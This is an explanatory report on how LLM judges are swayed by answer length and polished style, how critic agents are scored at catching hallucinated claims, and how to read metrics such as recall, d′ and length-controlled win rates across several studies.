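# Length and fluency bias in LLM judges, and critic agents that look for hallucinated claims

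## What judges, critics and hallucinated claims are, and how detection is scored

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes replies to written requests. An LLM judge is an LLM that scores an answer, usually one that another model wrote, or picks the better of two answers. Developers use LLM judges to compare models, produce training signals and check the output of systems already in use.

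An answer's length, tone or polish can shift an LLM judge's verdict even when the content stays the same, and the judge can pass an answer that contains a false statement. A common remedy is to add a second model, called a critic agent, that only looks for errors. Testing whether this works largely means counting how many false statements the critic finds and how many correct ones it wrongly flags, and comparing the results with what the judge would have done alone. The counts depend on what qualifies as a false statement, which researchers disagree on.

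### The LLM judge

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes every LLM judge with one formula, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes one or more candidate answers C and returns a result R.

In the simplest form, a judge scores a single candidate. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small language models rate 1,600 article summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and compared their ratings with those of people. Fluency is a legitimate quality to rate, but it becomes a problem when it raises the rating for something else.

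In the pairwise form, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same request. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so a common precaution, described by Li and colleagues, is to run the judge twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. A pairwise verdict is only relative, so the winning answer, or even both answers, may still contain a false statement.

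A judge can also grade against a reference, an answer the examiner already takes to be right. In the procedure described by *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, applied it to 400 trivia questions and told the judges to reply with only one of those two words. A reference differs from a source, which is the material an answer was supposed to stay faithful to, such as the article behind a summary or the passages a search retrieved. A reference is a finished answer, so it exists only where somebody has already worked one out.

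Judges took over much of this work from people because human rating is slow and expensive and the older automatic measures are crude. An exact-match test fails a right answer if the model puts it in a sentence, and measures that count overlapping words do badly on open-ended text. Human rating is also hard to scale to the volume of output. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, note that experts needed substantial effort to annotate a few thousand outputs, which a deployed system can produce in seconds.

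Judges are still measured against human labels. In Thakur and colleagues' study of trivia answers, three human annotators agreed with their own majority vote 98.5% of the time on average. Labels this consistent make it possible to tell when a judge is wrong. Human labels are less reliable on harder material, so measurements of a judge's errors there are less reliable too.

### What counts as a hallucinated claim

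A hallucinated claim is a statement in a model's answer that is false, or that is not supported by the source it should be based on. The definition has two parts because researchers have used the word in both senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summarization then used it for passages that the original document does not support, even if they are true. It came to mean factual error later, as models began to answer questions from memory.

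In one of their examples, an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says it exceeded them, so the claim contradicts the source. In another, a model without a source document is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the claim is false about the world. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, calls agreement with the input faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality.

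An answer can be true and still contradict the passage the model was given. Suppose the passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would count this as an error, but one who studies general knowledge would not. Liu and colleagues conclude that any test of hallucination has to specify which facts are authoritative and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An answer then counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

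Their scheme also has a third value, "unknown", for claims that the authoritative facts neither confirm nor rule out. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones add material that nobody can verify against it; *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, explains both of these widely used terms. Liu and colleagues would not automatically call an unverifiable addition a hallucination, but under the definition above it is one whenever the answer was supposed to keep to a source.

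A check that looks only for contradictions can miss false claims that the reference text neither contains nor contradicts. *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, includes a test of such claims. Judges that were given the reference text and checked for consistency with it accepted 42 of 300 corrupted claims and all 300 clean ones.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures hallucination against the model's training data and input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 gives Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction is useful for people building models, since the two faults need different repairs, but it is of little help in scoring a judge. The judge normally cannot inspect another model's training data, and the user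 receives a false statement either way, so a stale fact counts as a hallucinated claim here.

### The critic agent and its neighbours

A critic agent is a model instructed to look for errors in an answer, or in a judge's verdict on it, and to state each objection. The primary judge is the judge that gives the verdict when no critic is present. Unlike the primary judge, the critic has deliberately one-sided instructions and raises objections specific enough for someone to check one at a time.

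*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) contains a prompt that asks a judge to look for the kinds of problems a critic would. The model receives a question and an answer, without any source, and checks for suspiciously specific details, contradictions of well-known facts, false confidence, internal inconsistency and plausible fabrication. It then returns a probability that the answer contains a hallucination, a confidence score and free-text reasoning, whereas a critic would list the problems it found.

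Unlike a critic, a second judge answers the same question as the first and votes on the answer. Laddha and colleagues, for example, formed juries of three models and took the majority label. A critic can work without a vote by giving its objections to the primary judge, which can act on them or disregard them.

Debaters criticise, but each also gives its own verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEval, in which several agents discuss an answer as equals. Laddha and colleagues tested a protocol in which three agents give independent verdicts, then criticise and revise for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, a majority vote decides.

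A fact-checking program runs a set procedure and does not write criticism in the ordinary sense. Kumar and colleagues built one around an entailment model, a small model that only checks whether a statement follows from a text. The border between these programs and critics is not sharp, since some of the judging agents in the survey by You and colleagues call a search engine, a code interpreter or a theorem prover, and a critic may do the same. It is still a critic as long as the language model chooses what to check and writes the objection. The survey also mentions a "Judge the Judge" evaluator that reviews the decisions of earlier agents, which is close to a critic of verdicts.

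### Counting catches and mistakes

From here on, the thing to detect is the error. A judge or critic that flags a hallucinated answer has made a catch, and one that passes it has made a miss. Flagging a sound answer is a false alarm. Four measures follow:

- Recall is the share of hallucinated answers (or claims) that the judge or critic flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers (or claims) that it flags.
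- Precision is the share of its flags that point at a real error.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of sound items left alone. Guessing scores 0.5.

Detection scores depend on whether they count answers or claims. If an answer makes twenty claims and one is false, the whole answer counts as hallucinated, but only one of its twenty claims does. A critic may also flag this answer because it mistakes a true claim for a false one. That counts as a correct detection when scoring answers, but as a false alarm when scoring claims.

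These terms can have the reverse meaning in the original papers. Many papers treat "correct" as the thing to detect, so a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the judge accepted, which this report calls a miss. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 15% on mathematics for one judge, Gemma-2-27b, and describes the judge as overly permissive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses "sensitivity" for the share of correct answers accepted, which is the opposite of recall as defined above. *JuryProbe* uses a clearer name, "false-accept rate", for the miss rate.

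In an invented example, a model has written 100 answers, of which 20 contain a hallucination and 80 are sound. The primary judge flags 5 of the 20 hallucinated answers and 4 of the 80 sound ones. A critic flags 17 of the 20 and 16 of the 80. The last row and last column of the table concern the threshold, which is explained next.

| | Caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | d′ |
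|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary judge | 5 | 4 | 56% | 0.60 | 81% | 0.97 |
| Critic | 17 | 16 | 52% | 0.83 | 81% | 1.88 |
| Judge with a lower threshold | about 11 | 16 | 41% | 0.68 | 75% | 0.97 |

Accuracy, the share of all 100 answers classified correctly, is 81% for both the judge and the critic, so it doesn't show how they differ. A judge that passed every answer would score 80%, because 80 of the answers are sound.

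Precision depends on how common hallucinations are. If 5 answers in 100 were hallucinated instead of 20, the same critic, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would be right in only about 18% of its flags. Precision figures from test sets with different shares of hallucinated answers are therefore not comparable.

The errors also distort any score built on the verdicts. In the example the judge passes 91 answers, so a benchmark that took its word would report 91% accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is 80%. The critic passes 67 and would make the same model look far worse than it is. Lee and colleagues adapt a correction from medical testing which, in the terms used here, reads:

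true share of sound answers = (share passed − miss rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the judge this gives (0.91 − 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.80, and for the critic (0.67 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.20) = 0.80. The correction requires error rates measured on answers with human labels. When recall is barely above the false-alarm rate, a small error in either changes the result a lot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluation reports state whether scores are raw or corrected and include diagnostics of the judge's quality.

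### Threshold and discrimination

The critic caught 17 hallucinations and the judge caught 5, but the critic also raised four times as many false alarms. A model told to find errors will probably flag more claims, both hallucinated and correct, so some of the critic's extra catches may come from that alone rather than from better detection.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with human observers, can separate the two effects. Suppose the judge gives each answer a suspicion score. The scores for sound answers form a bell curve, and the scores for hallucinated answers form a second, overlapping bell curve with a higher average. The judge flags any answer whose score exceeds a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two curves. Moving the threshold changes how many answers of each kind are flagged but doesn't change that distance.

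The distance has the symbol d′ ("d-prime"), and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in the present terms is:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The z value of each rate is the distance between the threshold and the middle of one curve, so subtracting one value from the other cancels out the threshold.

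For the judge, z(25%) is −0.67 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is about 0.97. For the critic, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.88. These values mean that, given one hallucinated and one sound answer drawn at random, the judge would rank the hallucinated one as more suspect about 75% of the time, and the critic would do so about 91% of the time.

If the judge's threshold were lowered until it also raised 16 false alarms, with its discrimination still at 0.97, it would catch about 11 of the 20. So about 6 of the critic's 12 additional catches would have come from lowering the judge's threshold, without a critic, and the other 6 reflect better discrimination. To reach 17 catches by lowering the threshold alone, the judge would have to flag about 42 of the 80 sound answers. A rise in recall does not by itself show that a critic discriminates better, so the false-alarm rate has to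 be reported with it.

Real judges do shift their thresholds. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five LLMs audited restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence of the violation was always in view. The experiment varied only the account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work and whether labels tied each piece of evidence to a restaurant. Without the labels, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most elaborate one. The judges still caught practically every error (99%, then 100%), but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, and d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68. They had become more suspicious, but no less able to tell good recommendations from bad. The exact d′ values deserve some caution, because z has no finite value at 100% and the researchers had to apply a standard correction. It is safer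 to conclude only that d′ did not fall.

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculate that the added suspicion in their experiment would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. In the invented example, the critic catches 12 more errors than the judge but raises 12 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed error is at all worse than a false alarm.

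The formula also assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes with the threshold, and so does the estimate of 11 catches. It also may not be possible to move a language model's threshold without changing anything else. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three models through 168,000 trials to test whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, shifts only the threshold. Raising the temperature also changed discrimination. Small samples make d′ noisy as well. If the critic in the example had caught 15 of the 20 instead of 17, its d′ would have been about 1.52.

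## How a judge comes to prefer longer answers

A longer answer is often better. If someone asks how to reset a router and whether the reset will erase the settings, an answer to both questions is more useful than an answer to the first alone. It will usually be longer too, and a judge is right to prefer it. But repeating every instruction in different words would make the answer longer without adding information, and a judge that rates it higher for the repetition has a length bias.

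Length bias is the change in a verdict that an answer's length causes while its content stays the same. For a pairwise judge, take an answer A, a rival answer B and a padded version A⁺ that makes the same claims as A in more words. Then

length bias = P(judge picks A⁺ over B) − P(judge picks A over B)

The value is positive when the judge favors longer answers and negative when it favors shorter ones. For a judge that scores one answer at a time, average scores replace the two probabilities. Most papers call the effect verbosity bias and define it only as a preference for longer answers, which leaves the opposite preference without a name.

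It is hard to change an answer's length without changing its content. Researchers usually have a language model write the padded version, and that model may add a useful example, drop a step or make the prose clumsier. They can instead compare ordinary answers of different lengths, but longer answers tend to contain more, so a preference for length looks the same as a preference for completeness. Each of the measures below avoids one of these problems but has the other.

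### Where the preference comes from

The usual explanation starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods developers use to train chat models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model, typically an LLM that returns a single score instead of text, learns to predict which answer they will choose. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. If raters pick the longer answer somewhat more often, for good reasons or bad, length becomes an easy way to predict their choices.

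Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this process on three sets of preference data. Most of the rise in reward during training came from answers getting longer. Training with a reward for length alone still reproduced most of the gains that ordinary RLHF gives over a model trained only on example answers. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which picked up length patterns in the preference data too readily. Countermeasures such as balancing the data by length kept answers shorter, but not equally well in every setting.

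Human raters cannot be the whole explanation, because *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wachi and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. This would be expected if reward models exaggerate a mild human preference and chat models absorb the exaggerated version. The last step is an inference, because Singhal and colleagues examined how trained models write, and a model that writes long answers may not prefer them when judging.

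Developers have also since replaced the models in both studies. The mechanism could still operate, but its effect depends on which answers raters prefer and reward models score highly at the time, and developers have known about the length problem for several years.

### Four ways to measure it

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the widely used MT-Bench questions for chat models, includes an early test of whether judges prefer longer answers. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the original ones, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on 2.

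The longer answer here is clearly no better, so a failure is easy to interpret. A pass is weaker evidence, because a judge may notice such blatant duplication and still favour an answer with subtler padding, and because the test uses only 23 answers.

**The length-controlled win rate.** AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its share of wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected this score with a regression. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, they fit

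P(m wins on x) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term is the difference in general quality between the two models. In the second, Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so an answer ten times too long counts for little more than one three times too long. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for one model than for the other.

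The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In an invented example with only the first two terms, suppose that a model is as good as the baseline, that φ is 0.8, and that the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, so the model wins 65% of its comparisons, but its corrected win rate is 50%.

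The correction made the leaderboard harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues asked the same GPT-4 model for concise, normal and verbose answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought the rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers.

The regression removes whatever in the verdicts correlates with length. If a model writes more on certain instructions because it has more to say, and wins there for that reason, the regression wrongly attributes some of the credit to length through φ. The method also corrects only a model's total score, so a developer can't use it to find which individual verdicts were wrong.

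When every pair has one correct answer and one wrong one, a simpler measure of length bias is the accuracy gap, which is the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. Saito and colleagues proposed a similar measure that uses the human choice in place of the correct answer.

In a set of 100 such pairs, the correct answer might be longer in 50. A judge that gets 45 of those right, but only 30 of the other 50, has an accuracy gap of 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points. Its overall accuracy is 75%. A judge with the same overall accuracy but no length bias would get about 75% right in both halves.

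A preference for length works like a threshold shift in signal detection theory, since it moves the point at which the judge chooses the longer answer. Under the theory's bell-curve assumptions, this judge would reach about 78% accuracy if it had no length preference but could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones equally well. The preference behind a 30-point gap therefore lowers overall accuracy by only about 3 points on this balanced set, and would be hard to detect from overall accuracy alone. It would lower accuracy far more on a set where the correct answer was usually the shorter one. The gap can also arise without any bias if the pairs with a short correct answer are harder.

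CALM, a benchmark of twelve judge biases from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests for length bias by padding one answer in a pair and counting how many verdicts change. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes the procedure in detail and builds on it.

The pairs come from mathematics and science questions with known solutions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct and equally complete answers to each question, but the worse one is harder to follow. In one pair about the price of a pen, the better answer gives the calculation in three plain sentences, while the worse one includes the phrase "the mag minus a buck". GPT-4-Turbo then lengthened the worse answer, following instructions to add relevant but redundant sentences without changing the facts or style. The judge sees each pair both before and after the worse answer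 is lengthened.

The share of verdicts that stay the same is the robustness rate. By itself it mixes two things, because a language model may change its verdict when it receives the identical prompt a second time. CALM records this separately as the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other:

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

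When the worse answer was padded, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 81% of its verdicts, against 97% when the same comparison was repeated without padding. It therefore changed 16 more verdicts per 100 with padding. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, kept 97% in both cases, so padding made little difference to how often it changed its verdict.

The excess slightly understates the effect of padding when the judge is inconsistent. Suppose that, out of 100 verdicts, chance changes 10 and padding independently changes 20. Two verdicts are changed by both and so return to the original. That leaves 18 changed only by padding and 8 changed only by chance, or 26 in total. Subtracting the 10 chance changes gives an excess of 16, although padding changed 20.

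The excess also counts a switch from the worse answer to the better one the same as a switch in the opposite direction. A second measure, such as accuracy, is needed to show whether the changes did harm.

### Three studies from 2026, three results

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found a strong preference for longer answers in three of five judges. (The trivia study by Thakur and colleagues is a different paper with the same main title.) But in *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that current judges penalize padding.

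| | Soumik, April | Norman and colleagues, June | Lukassen and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 | 2,391 | 500, each tested with either answer padded |
| Why one answer is longer | A model elaborated on a short answer | Two models answered differently | A model added redundant sentences |
| Measure | Share choosing the longer answer minus share choosing the shorter | Correlation between length difference and verdict | Changed verdicts beyond chance, and accuracy |
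| LLM judges | 5, from 2024 and 2025 | 21, from 2024 to 2026 | 2 from 2024, 5 from 2026 |
| Main result | From −0.12 to +0.44 | All below 0.011 | The 2026 judges turn against padded answers |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 | Slightly against padding on the better answer |

#### Elaborated answers

Soumik took short answers, averaging 64 words, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand them to an average of 178 words without adding facts. The judge could pick either version or call a tie, which was the expected verdict. Llama 3.3 (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured the longer version. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version (−0.12).

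A second set of pairs tested whether the judges recognised completeness. Soumik cut 25 comprehensive answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length and paired each with its original. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the pairs. A judge that simply preferred longer answers would also pass this test, so the result is weak evidence that Llama or the Gemini models recognise completeness. It is stronger evidence for Claude and GPT-4o, which favoured longer answers only when they were more complete.

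These scores come from only 50 pairs, so they are less precise than they look. Claude's −0.12 is a margin of six verdicts, which chance could produce, while Llama's +0.44 is a margin of 22. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the original answer. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, so they do not test padding. One of the paper's summary claims, that every judge preferred the shorter version, contradicts its own results. The claim probably dates from an earlier analysis that scored answers by their position on the page.

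The preference for longer answers also changed with the prompt. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before the verdict, GPT-4o's preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Claude's rose to +0.14 with a prompt that combined this reasoning with a scoring rubric and was run with the answers in both orders. The same instructions made some judges agree more with human verdicts on MT-Bench, so better agreement doesn't show that length bias has gone away. None of Soumik's strategies reduced length bias in all five judges.

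#### Ordinary answers

Norman and colleagues examined 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's. Llama 3.3 has a value of +0.44 in Soumik's study and 0.001 in Norman's. Since both studies tested the same model, a difference that large must come from their methods.

Norman and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, without padding any, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. A correlation of 1 would mean that the verdict followed length perfectly, and 0 that the two had no linear relation. The largest of the 21 correlations was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 were below 0.005. They credit the measure to Dubois and colleagues, but it lacks the parts of Dubois and colleagues' regression that separate length from quality.

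Without that separation, a correlation near zero does not show that length has no effect on a judge's verdicts. Suppose half of the longer answers are longer because they are more complete and the other half because they ramble. A judge that rewards completeness and penalizes rambling would pick the longer answer about half the time, so the correlation would be near zero even though padding affected many verdicts. The low values are consistent with a judge that strongly favors or penalizes padding, if something else about the longer answers offsets that effect.

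The 21 correlations are also surprisingly low. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction, and all 21 are closer to zero than that. Judges that see the same pairs tend to deviate together, which makes the cluster less remarkable. Still, one would expect fuller answers to win a little more often in everyday comparisons, so the calculation is worth repeating independently before relying on it.

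Norman and colleagues caution that they used one prompt template and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, and that their result doesn't prove length bias is solved. They still recommend that people who validate judges stop emphasizing length bias under standard pairwise prompts. The October results make that advice look premature.

#### Redundant answers

Lukassen and colleagues gave CALM's tests to seven LLM judges and to eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They shuffled the order of the answers, because CALM's released data always show the better one first. They also used CALM's own prompt to pad the better answer, because CALM pads only the worse one. The judges had instructions not to let length influence them.

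A test that pads the worse answer, as CALM's original version does, can catch a judge that rewards padding but not one that punishes it. A judge that punishes padding will look unaffected or even more accurate on that test, because padding leads it to err only when the better answer is padded. The table gives the share of verdicts that favor the better answer.

| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
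|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

As the older literature suggests, GPT-3.5 Turbo favours padded answers, so its accuracy rises when the better answer is padded and falls when the worse one is. By contrast, the median accuracy of the five 2026 judges drops from 97% to 85% when the better answer is padded and hardly changes when the worse one is. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if it clearly exceeds 5 changed verdicts in 100 beyond chance. All five judges exceed that threshold when the better answer is padded, but none does on CALM's original version of the test.

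Typed decision models reacted less to padding. Their median accuracy fell from 99% to 94% when the better answer was padded, and three of the eight crossed the threshold. One of them, Clef Flash, still favored whichever answer was padded. Most of these models are LLMs with extra training, so knowing that a judge is a typed decision model isn't enough to tell which way its length bias runs.

All of these judges saw the same pairs, so the contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors reflects the models, not the methods. Its cause is unknown. The companies do not publish their training data, and Lukassen and colleagues do not try to explain the difference. Raters and developers may have come to dislike long-winded answers, and the newer judges may have learned that dislike in the same way earlier judges learned to prefer longer answers, but no study has tested this.

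#### Why the results differ

Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the kind of text added. Soumik's expansions elaborated on answers of about 64 words, and a reader could reasonably find some of them more helpful. CALM's padding is redundant by design. Its padded solution to the pen problem, for instance, ends with "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1". A judge could therefore be consistent in preferring Soumik's longer answers but not CALM's.

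The tests also differ in what the longer answer is compared with. Soumik's judges compared an answer with a longer version of itself, so even a slight preference for length could decide the verdict. In CALM's pairs, that preference has to outweigh a difference in clarity, so a 12-point fall in accuracy suggests a stronger preference than the same fall would in Soumik's test.

GPT-4o is the only judge in all three studies, although the exact version may vary. It was near neutral each time, at least under the plainest prompts, which suggests that the studies partly agree. The October study did not test Llama 3.3 or the Gemini 2.5 models, which had the strongest preference for length in Soumik's test. Nobody has shown whether these models would also reward plain redundancy.

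All three studies used pairwise comparisons, so they don't show how length affects a judge that scores a single answer.

### Whether punishing padding is a bias

Lukassen and colleagues count a reaction against padding as a bias because padding should not change which answer is better. The judges were also explicitly told to ignore length, and the worse answer in each pair was still just as hard to follow. On this view, a judge that stops preferring a clear answer because it is wordy has wrongly treated wordiness as a more serious fault than being hard to follow.

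However, there is a good case for the judges, and part of it comes from CALM's own materials. The prompt that produced the pairs describes a clear answer as one that "uses concise language and structure", so padding the better answer removes some of what made it better. The padded version contains the same facts, but it takes longer to read and the filler makes the result harder to find. An editor would mark it down. An instruction to ignore length does not clearly stop a judge from taking bad writing into account.

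The pattern of changed verdicts partly fits this reading. When one of the 2026 LLM judges changed its verdict after the better answer in a pair was padded, another judge did too 46% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge kept its verdict. So several judges viewed certain padded answers less favorably. Padding may have made those answers worse than their rivals, or the pairs may have been close to begin with. Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional tone changed verdicts more than padding did, and they note that only human judgments of the same items could separate such explanations for the effect of tone. The same is true for padding, and no one has collected those judgments.

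A penalty for padding is reasonable when the judge's task is to choose the answer a user would rather read, though how large the penalty should be is an open question. If the task is to decide which answer is correct, the penalty is a bias, because redundant sentences don't affect whether a claim is true.

The fall from 97% to 85% belongs to the first kind of task. Both answers in each of CALM's pairs reach the correct result, so a judge that switched chose a muddled correct answer over a clear one, and the padding did not lead it to accept a false claim. A direct test of the second kind would pair a wordy true answer with a concise false one and count how often the judge chose the false one. None of the three studies did this. The detection experiments discussed later address whether length hides false claims.

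For anyone using a judge now, the change in the direction of the bias matters more than the uncertainty about the label. A fixed penalty for long answers would have offset GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for them, but it would add to the penalty that the 2026 judges in the October study already apply. The regression of Dubois and colleagues works better because it estimates φ from the verdicts, and the estimate can be negative. For a single judge, the padding test shows both the direction and the size of the effect if each answer is padded in turn.

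## How polished style sways a judge

Two answers of the same length can make the same claims and still read very differently. Style bias is the change in a verdict that fluency, tone, formatting or a show of authority causes while the content stays the same. The measure is the same as for length bias, except that A* is answer A in another style instead of a padded version of it:

style bias = P(judge picks A* over B) − P(judge picks A over B)

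A positive value means the judge rewards the new style, and a negative value means the judge penalizes it. Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so a judge that rewards polish can easily pass a false claim. A judge that penalizes an unusual style can reject a true claim.

### Fluency, tone, formatting and authority

The table shows one true sentence in five versions. The book in the last row is invented.

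| Style cue | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Danube flows through ten countries. | |
| Fluency | Danube it flow through the ten country. | Clarity |
| Emotional tone | Ten countries! Can you believe how far the Danube goes? | Clarity and politeness |
| Formatting | **Countries on the Danube:** 10 | Clarity, often for the better |
| Authority | The Danube flows through ten countries (Keller, 2014, *Rivers of Europe*, p. 88). | Content |

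Fluency is hard to change without also affecting clarity. A misspelt word rarely hides the meaning, but broken grammar can slow a reader down or make a sentence ambiguous, and a judge may fairly mark an answer down for that.

Tone is easier to separate from content, since a cheerful answer can give the same facts as a neutral one. But a rewrite with too many exclamations can make those facts hard to find. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore made only small changes to tone and had people confirm that the rated quality of the answers stayed the same.

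Formatting is the easiest cue to isolate, because researchers can add or remove headings and bold type without changing a word. But a judge's preference for formatting can be justified. Ten installation steps, for example, are clearer as a list than as a paragraph.

Adding a citation to an answer changes its content, because it adds the claim that a source exists and supports the answer. A real citation helps the reader check the answer, but an invented one is a hallucinated claim. Confident wording also adds a claim. "Undoubtedly" expresses how sure the writer is, and that claim may be wrong even if the rest of the sentence is right.

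A judge may also accept a polished false answer because it lacks the knowledge to detect the error. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call this a judgment error and reserve "bias" for verdicts that change with something irrelevant to the task. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, takes 500 pairs of answers for each of twelve biases and adds a cue such as a citation, attractive formatting or a confident phrase. A strong LLM then removes pairs in which the cue changed which answer is better, and the bias score counts only pairs that the judge got right before the cue was added. Across 18 judges, they found significant biases that varied by judge.

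Counting only those pairs removes most errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but the filter may introduce another bias. If the filtering model is as biased against emotional answers as the judges are, it will discard some of the pairs that would have revealed the judges' bias.

### Older judges and factual errors

Experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 suggest that judges of that period often gave style more weight than accuracy. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, measured this with deliberately flawed answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, each in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were true but written as a learner of English might write them. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers checked every answer and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

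In one answer with major errors, the advice for stress is ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a made-up combination of flute-playing and yoga. An ungrammatical answer includes the advice to "get with plenty sleep", which is good advice despite the clumsy wording.

GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all 5,280 comparisons. So did crowd workers, while 20 experts judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings R gives the expected chance of winning:

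P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A 100-point lead, for example, means winning about 64% of the time. The table gives ratings for seven of the twelve kinds of answer.

| Answer (about 100 words unless stated) | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 | 970 |
| One minor factual error | 1415 | 1265 | 1137 | 1074 |
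| About three minor factual errors | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
| About three major factual errors | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |
| True, with spelling errors | 1213 | 1126 | 1138 | 1041 |
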